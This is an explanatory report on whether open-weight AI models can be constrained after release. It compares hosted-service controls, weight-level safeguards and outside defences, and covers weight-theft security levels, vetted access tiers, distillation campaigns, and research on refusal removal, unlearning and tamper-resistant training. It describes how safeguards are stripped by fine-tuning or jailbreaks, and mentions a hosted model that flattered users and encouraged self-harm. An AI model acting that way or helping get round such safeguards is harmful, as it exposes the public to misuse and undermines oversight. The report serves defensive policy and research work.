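# Can security engineering constrain open-weight AI models after their weights are released?

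## Which controls disappear when weights are released

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight AI model, the numbers that training produces. Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude is a closed-weight model, which means the developer keeps the weights and everyone else uses the model through a website, app or programming interface (API) that the developer controls. Most measures that now limit misuse of the strongest models are part of that service, and anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the service.

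Many people call such models "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, instead uses "open-weight", because most of these developers publish the weights but not the training code and data. Openness ranges from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chatbots, APIs, and APIs that let customers adapt the model without seeing its weights, to models published with all their code and data.

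### What weights are, and how people run and change them

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program. The program splits text into fragments called tokens, turns each token into numbers and passes these through many layers of arithmetic, with the weights as multipliers. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Running a model means repeating that loop on a fast enough chip. The weights contain everything the model kept from its training, including grammar, chemistry, how to write software and the tendency to decline certain requests.

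To train a model, a developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and, after each batch, adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct next token more probable. For a leading model, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model in the same way, but uses much less data and costs far less. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, for example. Developers also use fine-tuning for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model too, and fine-tuning works as well for removing refusals as for adding them.

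The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and some skill, but one capable group can overcome that barrier for many others. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the kind of model the framework covers.

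### One harmful request, two systems

Suppose someone wants a working exploit for a flaw in a hospital's remote-access software. They first try Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched as a hosted service in June 2026.

People who use a hosted model need an account, which gives the developer a chance to find out who they are, though how much it learns varies. When the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12 to keep foreign nationals off Fable 5, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and blocked, then screens each request. If it blocks a question on cybersecurity or biology, a different model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If a request gets past the classifier,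 the model may still refuse it because of its training, and a hosted service can also check the answer before sending it. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, and it can close the account of someone who keeps trying.

The developer can also change the system later for everyone at once. The government's order followed a report of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all customers. While they were off, it trained a better classifier against the reported behaviour, according to 9to5Google's account of the company's announcement. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

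These layers can fail. In the same statement, Anthropic said that probably no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will likely find a universal jailbreak. A hosted service still gives the developer several chances to catch a harmful request and the ability to repair the system after a miss.

Now the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine. There is no account, and no classifier unless they install one. Some developers publish filters with the weights, which help businesses that want them and prevent some accidents, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) calls it trivial for a user with the model to disable them. The developer receives no logs, so it has nobody to ban. The response to the exploit request now depends on what is in the weights.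 The model may refuse because its refusal training is stored in the weights, but anyone who has them can remove that training cheaply. It may also answer badly because it never learned the subject.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists other things that anyone with a copy of the weights can do without the developer's help or knowledge: combine the model with others, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, build it into an agent that acts through software tools, and pass on the result. A company can also offer an open-weight model as a hosted service with every filter in place, but those filters apply only to people who use the service, and an attacker can download the weights instead.

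### Three places where a control can sit

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the guide *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* in August 2025. The guide divides safeguards by type into those built into the model, those attached to it, and procedures such as audits and staged release. Sorting controls by where they act is more useful for working out which ones remain after the weights are released.

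**Controls in the service** act on the traffic between user and model. They include identity checks, filters, logs, bans, updates and withdrawal. They work only if every request must pass through a single point, which a downloaded copy doesn't have.

**Controls in the weights** are included in every copy of the model. The most common is refusal training. Another is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Developers can also embed a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that helps investigators trace a copy but does not prevent its use. An attacker can try to defeat any of these controls by altering the weights, in private and as often as they like.

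**Controls in the outside world** act on what an attacker needs besides the model. Websites that host models can take down dangerous versions. Suppliers of computing power can check their customers. Software owners can fix the flaw the exploit relies on, and companies that make DNA to order can screen sequences and buyers. Fixing the flaw blocks the hospital attack whether the exploit came from Claude, an altered copy of GLM-5.3 or a human expert.

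| Control | Where it acts | What it depends on | Does it survive release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and account bans | Service | The developer decides who gets access | No. A website can check people before a download, but has no hold on later copies |
| Input and output filters | Service | Every request passes through the developer's system | No. The user of a copy can leave them out |
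| Logging and monitoring | Service | The developer can see the traffic | No |
| Updates to safeguards | Service | The developer runs the only version | No. Holders of copies may adopt an update or ignore it |
| Withdrawal of the model | Service | The developer holds the only weights | No |
| Refusal training | Weights | Nobody alters the weights | Only until someone removes it |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Weights | The user cannot supply the missing knowledge | Largely, though a user can add documents or train the model further |
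| Watermarks in the weights | Weights | The pattern outlasts later changes | In part. They help with tracing and prevent nothing |
| Removal from hosting sites | Outside world | The sites cooperate and find altered versions | In part. It slows the spread and leaves existing copies alone |
| Checks on buyers of computing power | Outside world | The attacker needs a supplier, and the supplier checks | Yes, against people who need a lot of it |
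| Repairing vulnerable software | Outside world | Owners install the fix in time | Yes |
| Screening DNA orders | Outside world | Suppliers take part and recognise the danger | Yes |

"Yes" in the last column means only that releasing the weights does not switch the control off. The fix still does not protect a hospital that never installs it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence on how well most outside defences work against harms from AI, and the table should not be taken to show that they can fully replace the controls in its upper rows.

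### Why nobody can undo a release

Model weights are ordinary data that anyone who has them can copy exactly, and each copy runs without any connection to the developer, so the developer cannot shut it down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists controls available to the developer of a closed model: detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge, controlling who gets access, and withdrawing the model. It says these are "lost permanently" after an open release, because people can remove the safeguards, pass copies on, and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. It describes the resulting misuse risk from a model with dangerous capabilities as persistent and irreversible.

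In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, by Casper and colleagues' count, people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

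According to the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 guide, a developer who regrets releasing a model can slow its spread by halting downloads and can make it obsolete sooner by releasing a safer replacement. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that removing a model from the big hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Determined ones can look for a copy elsewhere. A replacement probably has a similarly uneven effect, since people who want the best general model will switch to it, while those who want the old model for its missing safeguards have good reason to keep it.

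Releasing weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer who withholds them can still release them later. Releasing too late forfeits some months of benefit, but releasing a dangerous model too early creates a risk that lasts indefinitely. This favours caution when the evidence is unclear, though how much caution depends on how valuable those months of benefit are.

### Why people release weights, and want them released

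A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own premises, so that confidential records never reach an outside company. It pays for computing power but pays the developer no fee. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) attributes organisations' adoption of these models to lower costs, data privacy and greater control.

The value of independence from a supplier is harder to measure, but the Fable suspension gives some idea of it. Customers who had built their work on that model lost it in an evening because of a dispute between its developer and a government. Nobody can withdraw a copy on the customer's own machine, so customers can depend on it, but for the same reason a dangerous release can't be reversed. Just Security, a US policy journal, expects that most governments, universities and small companies will never have the money to build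 a leading model themselves, so this independence matters particularly to them. *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

Researchers also need weights for safety work that examines or alters a model's internals, which an ordinary API does not allow. Stephen Casper, who has spent years studying how safeguards fail, said in a talk that it is "really hard to overstate" how beneficial open models are in spreading power and enabling safety research (Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*).

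Security teams have their own reason to use open-weight models. A defender looking for flaws in the hospital's software types much the same request as the attacker, so a filter that blocks one will often block the other. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. Defenders can adapt an open-weight model to their own systems and keep using it during an incident, even if a provider's filters would have blocked their questions.

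Companies on both sides of the public argument have a financial interest in the outcome, though that doesn't settle whether their arguments are good. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning the United States against broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia sells the chips that copies of these models run on. Anthropic, which urges more caution, sells access to closed models.

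### Two separate questions

Any security measure therefore raises the questions of whether protection inside one system can limit misuse in another, and whether defence can improve faster than dangerous capabilities spread.

Fable's classifier has no effect on a copy of GLM-5.3, but security work on one system may still affect the other indirectly. Protecting closed weights from theft keeps the strongest models from becoming downloadable against their developers' wishes. Preventing distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, might delay an open-weight model of equal strength. Safeguards built into a model before release are copied along with its weights. Each of these measures needs its own evidence, because good results from the hosted service do not show that it works.

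The second question is about speed. New capabilities have usually appeared in closed-weight models some months before an open-weight model matched them. During this lead time, defenders can use the stronger closed models to find and repair weaknesses. The evidence is mostly the dates when an equally capable open model appeared, a fix came out, and hospitals installed it.

Safeguards on AI models can work even when the software those models might attack is poorly defended, and the reverse is also possible. If the filters on every hosted model worked perfectly, but hospitals left their software unrepaired until an equally capable open-weight model arrived, the delay would not have protected them. If every safeguard on every copy failed, but software owners had already fixed the flaws those copies could find, attackers would have an unrestricted model but far fewer places to use it. Tse and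 colleagues account for this in their test for release, under which the same model can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how well the society receiving it can absorb the harm. They also count open release among the things that strengthen defenders, so it can help both attackers and defenders.

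## Keeping the most capable models inside controlled systems

A developer that keeps its weights closed has to stop outsiders from copying them. It also has to decide who may use the model through its service and how many safeguards apply to each user. Doing both well protects only that developer's own model. Open-weight models elsewhere keep improving, so the main benefit is a delay before similar capabilities are openly available.

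RAND (2024), an American research organisation, singled out weights for protection because one file holds the results of all the spending on computing power, data and research. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays none of that, and running a stolen model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, meaning how the layers fit together, but an engineer can memorise that, and someone might work it out from the weights.

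### Guarding the weights

The first step is to keep fewer copies of the weights. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, reports that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. RAND recommends moving all copies to a small number of monitored servers and encrypting them. Staff then use the model through a limited program that lets them run it but not read the weights. Under the strictest protection, any weights that aren't serving customers are kept on a network with no outside connection, and even authorised staff cannot take much data out of the room.

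Encryption normally doesn't protect weights while they are in use, because a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them at that stage, using hardware that keeps the data unreadable even to someone who controls the rest of the machine. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

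The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them can make theft much slower. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes such limits. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief with a connection of ten gigabits per second could copy them in under half an hour. At one megabit per second, copying would take about six months, which leaves plenty of time for someone to notice. The right limit is hard to set because a busy service also sends out a lot of legitimate text. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

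None of this is enough if an employee helps the thief. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to weights and allows only approved programs on staff machines. These are among more than 100 controls it announced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Its policy at the time explicitly excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes this exclusion and argues that the company probably fell short even of the standard it had set. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version of the policy requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders as senior as the chief executive.

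RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could never be secure unless that number fell to the low tens. Others called a cut of that size unnecessary or unworkable.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts protection into five levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

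| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic access control |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Weights on servers only, logs of all sensitive activity, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Narrow interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
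| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND recommends many layers of security because it assumes that a strong attacker will get through some of them. It lists 38 ways to reach the weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-in, and a strong defense against one doesn't make up for a weak defense against another. A company with excellent software security could still have its weights stolen from a second copy it had forgotten about.

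In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. A first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026. Building a working data centre that meets the standard will take more work, particularly if it also has to serve customers over the internet.

The security levels are based mostly on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best-resourced states. Records of past attacks can't settle the disagreement because, according to the national security experts interviewed, most such operations never become public. The ratings are therefore more reliable for attacks by criminals than for attacks by intelligence services.

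### Who gets the version with fewer safeguards

A developer may want some people to have access to a model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale with safeguards that block or limit risky work, while Mythos is available only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic gave the first version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, its effort to secure widely used software. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, and each had to meet security requirements first.

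Since October, security teams have applied through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak, with tiers named Blue and Red.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens up | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, multifactor login |
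| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | The above, plus proof of relevant work, background checks, devices the organisation controls |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The above, plus a detailed review with the US government |
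| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations, governments | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some models | Identity, intended use, level of trust |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Models trained for cybersecurity, and fewer refusals on the newest general models | Approval of the organisation, with a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a large difference between the company's tiers in how often models completed requests for advanced techniques, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Daybreak Red. Blue removed the filters around Sol, but Sol still refused because of its training, whereas Red supplied a model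 with different training. An approved Red customer, whose identity OpenAI knows, therefore gets something similar to what an anonymous user can get by removing the refusals from an open-weight model.

Someone who takes over an approved account can also use that model until the developer notices, but doesn't get its weights. This is why OpenAI has required hardware security keys on individual Daybreak accounts since September, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived access keys for Defense Access on December 15. Both companies also restrict resale. For example, a security firm can use Claude on a client's behalf, but under the managed-services arrangement the client sees only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

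The checks are limited because organisations largely attest to their own security controls, and Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which leaves little time to investigate. The checks also shut out or delay people with good reasons to apply. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models. Demand has been pushing Red Team Access reviews past their two-week target.

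The US government may also have a say in who gets access to a developer's newest models. In July 2026, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the White House had begun deciding which companies could have these models. A White House official denied this and said that decisions on timing and scope rested entirely with the companies.

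### What the protection buys

Even if Anthropic did all of this perfectly, so that nobody stole the weights of Mythos and every approved user was honest, an attacker could still use another model against a hospital. Anthropic's precautions limit the attacker only until an open-weight model can find and exploit the same flaws as Mythos.

RAND says that once a model has become public, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". If a rival publishes an equal model instead, a company might still protect its own for commercial reasons. Its filters would still stop casual misusers who can't run a large model themselves, but they would add very little protection against a capable attacker.

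So protection provides lead time, which the UK AI Security Institute put at four to seven months for recent open models on cyber tasks. Lead time varies by capability. An open-weight model might match Mythos at finding flaws but remain well behind it in biology, in which case protecting Mythos would still matter for biology.

A developer's lead can end because someone steals the weights, a rival distils the model, or a rival reaches the same ability through its own work. Better security can do a lot to prevent theft and can make distillation slower and more expensive, but it does little to slow independent development.

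### Theft

Theft can end the lead suddenly, and the thief gets the whole model. RAND cites reports of leaks from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024, and says at least one of the leaked models was among the strongest at the time.

The effect of stolen weights depends on who has them. If someone posts them online, the closed-weight model becomes an open-weight one for everybody. An intelligence service would more likely keep them secret, so one state would gain the capability but ordinary criminals would not. Current protection is probably strongest against the people most likely to publish or sell the weights, and weakest against states. A developer at SL3 could therefore preserve most of the delay for hospitals while failing to keep its model from a determined government.

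### Distillation

A developer can distill a stronger model without a break-in, by asking it a very large number of questions and training a weaker model on the answers. The developer can also have the stronger model write practice tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

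Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Banning accounts did little to stop the companies, because they bought access from resellers who replaced each banned account with another. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

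In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a broader accusation in an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies said that Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, and that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data from distillation. They were more cautious about the Chinese state's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

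Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026), though the owners of those models had published them for others to use.

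The lead time that better monitoring could add depends on how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. The advisory called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build their models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, wrote in Just Security that it is part of the reason for China's rapid progress.

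The published counts of exchanges show how much a company collected. They don't measure how much worse its model would have been without those exchanges, and nobody has published that comparison. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's count, yet it made one of the two open models in the UK institute's recent comparison. It may have taken far more from other companies, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing. It may also simply be good at training models. The people making the strongest claims about distillation also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic, for instance, supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look more home-grown than it is.

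A single distillation request looks ordinary, so Anthropic's detection software searches for patterns such as thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. The company shares what it finds with other AI companies, cloud providers and governments. It has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers often exploited, and it is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 also declines requests that look like distillation and gives weaker answers about building cutting-edge AI.

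The US agencies go further and suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers get, without telling them. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way to know.

If the government's accusations are right, these measures have not stopped the practice. Anthropic described most of them in February, and according to the advisory, Z.ai was still extracting data months later. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Stan, 2026, *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). By then Fable 5 had been available for less than a month, counting the days before and after its suspension. Either a few weeks of access are enough to be useful, or Fable contributed only a small part of Kimi K3.

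Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last once detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If so, open models should fall further behind as detection improves. So far, however, the gap has narrowed in the UK institute's measurements, from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months now.

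A developer that sells a model's answers can't completely prevent distillation, but access tiers also let it limit who can get the most dangerous answers. Anonymous accounts can collect examples of Fable's coding and reasoning, but they have much less chance of collecting examples of Mythos writing exploits. A rival that distils the general skills would still have to develop the dangerous ones itself, which takes some time.

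### Independent development

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Fable 5. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Distillation may well have improved the underlying model, but monitoring at Anthropic or OpenAI could not have prevented Z.ai from training it on cyber tasks.

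Security can slow this kind of progress only by keeping research findings from spreading. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways they can leak. A researcher can pass on a useful idea about training in a brief conversation, without transferring terabytes of data that a network monitor might notice. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Even complete secrecy would not prevent other good researchers from having the same idea, and they already know from the release of a strong closed model that the result is possible. Chip restrictions may slow independent work more than secrecy does, but they are not part of a developer's own security.

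### If others will release anyway

Some people conclude that containment isn't worth the effort. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk. It recommends that they spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on cybersecurity. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, made a related complaint after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, saying that the rest of the world won't follow American rules.

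The Lawfare piece is right that containment won't last, at least for capabilities that several companies are close to reaching, but a delay still helps defenders. Governments and businesses are slow to tighten their cybersecurity, as the piece acknowledges, and they are better off if attackers get the model in six months than if they get it today. OpenAI defends Daybreak on these grounds, describing a "narrowing window" in which defenders can use the strongest models before attackers have anything similar. Glasswing's partners used their early access to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. The delay also starts again with each stronger model, so protecting the next one can be worthwhile even after an open-weight model has caught up with the last.

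The value of these months depends on who can use the model during them, and a developer that gives defenders no access wastes the time. Restrictions also become harder to justify as the period runs out. Once people can download a model that finds flaws as well as Fable does, preventing Fable from finding them does little to hinder a serious attacker but still obstructs the hospital's own security team.

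## Building safeguards into the weights before release

Any safeguard that reaches every user of an open-weight model must be built into the weights, and the developer has one chance to get it right. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any such safeguard. Developers can realistically aim to increase the amount of fine-tuning and data needed to remove it.

Researchers usually measure an attack by the number of training steps it takes, each of which adjusts the weights once after a small batch of examples. They also count the tokens of text the attacker needs. Neither count converts easily into money. Someone with the hardware and code to run a hundred steps can run several thousand for little more money, but good training text on a dangerous subject may be hard to find.

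### Refusal training

In refusal training, a developer collects harmful requests, writes a refusal for each, and fine-tunes the model until refusing becomes the most probable response. In a common variant, the developer pairs each request with a refusal and a helpful answer, then adjusts the weights to favour the refusal. Either way, the model keeps most of what it learned from textbooks and code. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

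An attacker therefore only has to make the model willing to answer again, without teaching it any chemistry or hacking. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful requests with answers was enough. Other attacks skip fine-tuning and suppress the internal signals that accompany a refusal. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, as it did in several studies cited in *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for tampering.

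Resistance to cleverly worded requests doesn't help much once a model's weights are released. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

### Unlearning

Unlearning goes further than refusal training. The developer trains a finished model to perform badly on a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities. The simplest method runs normal training in reverse on dangerous text, so that each adjustment makes the correct next token less probable. This tends to damage the model's general abilities too.

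Researchers have often used a gentler method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), as a point of comparison. Each layer of a model represents text as long lists of numbers. RMU trains the model so that text on the dangerous subject produces numbers close to a random pattern, while other text produces the same numbers as before. The later layers then receive little useful information about the dangerous subject, so the model answers questions on it poorly. Circuit breaking, a related method, pushes the numbers for harmful material in a direction unrelated to the original one.

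Models treated this way do badly on tests of the subject until someone fine-tunes them. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (individual weights). The model then scored 26% on a four-choice biology test, about the same as guessing. In four of the five attack settings tested, 40 or fewer training steps brought the score back above 60%. That is very little training for learning a subject from scratch, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights and the attack only had to make it accessible again.

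### Training against simulated attacks

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to prepare a model for this kind of attack by attacking it repeatedly during training, a method they called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They first applied an ordinary unlearning method to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, then trained it with TAR, which uses one training loop inside another.

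In the inner loop, the program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps on dangerous text, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, it measures how well the attacked copy handles the dangerous subject. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will do worse, with a penalty for any loss of general ability. The program then discards the copy and starts again. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the outer loop 750 times in their experiments on weapons-related knowledge.

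In simplified notation, both loops together look for the weights that minimise this sum:

$$\min_{w}\; a\,\mathbb{E}_{A \in S}\big[T(A(w), D)\big] + b\,R(w, O)$$

The second term, which protects general ability, has two parts of its own:

$$R(w, O) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in O}\big[P(w, x) + \lVert h_{w}(x) - h_{w_0}(x) \rVert^2\big]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $w$ | The model's weights, which the training adjusts |
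| $S$, $A$ | The set of simulated attacks, and one attack from it |
| $A(w)$ | The weights after that attack |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | The average over randomly chosen attacks or texts |
| $D$ | Text on the dangerous subject |
| $T$ | The tamper-resistance loss, a penalty that rises when the attacked copy handles that text well |
| $O$, $x$ | Ordinary text, and one piece of it |
| $R$ | The penalty for losing general ability |
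| $a$, $b$ | Fixed numbers that set how much each penalty counts (4 and 1 in the experiments on weapons-related knowledge) |
| $P(w, x)$ | The ordinary training error, meaning how badly the model predicts the next token of $x$ |
| $h_{w}(x)$ | The model's internal numbers while it processes $x$ |
| $w_0$ | The weights after the first unlearning stage, before TAR |
| $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ | The squared distance between two lists of numbers |

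The first term applies to the model after an attack, and the second applies to the model as the developer will publish it. Without the second term, the program could reach a perfect score by filling the weights with noise.

To calculate exactly how a change in the original weights affects the attacked copy, TAR would have to trace the change through all 64 steps, which is impractical. As a shortcut, it calculates what change would make the attacked copy worse at the dangerous subject, then applies that change to the original weights.

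The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded wrong predictions, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Rewarding uncertainty worked better. It made the attacked copy spread its predictions over many possible tokens, and the simulated attacker made little progress at any point.

The researchers tested the result with 28 fine-tuning attacks, most lasting 1,000 steps and some 5,000. The questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. A model that guessed at random would score about 25%.

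| Subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 57.7% | 31.3% | 67.3% | 54.9% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.6% | 27.6% | 68.2% | 57.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 39.9% | 29.5% | 68.2% | 55.8% |

TAR kept the scores close to what guessing would produce, but it lowered general-knowledge scores by 10 to 12 points. Few developers would accept that loss, since it could cancel out much of the improvement from a newer model. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, the model complied with 64% of harmful requests, compared with 73% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

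Two of the 28 attacks succeeded, both using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Tamirisa and colleagues expected later work to fix this easily, but the approach has a general problem, because the defender has to guess which attacks to simulate and the attacker can pick one that the defender left out. According to Casper and colleagues, no defence added after pretraining had lasted more than several hundred steps when other researchers tested it.

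### Longer simulations and slower training

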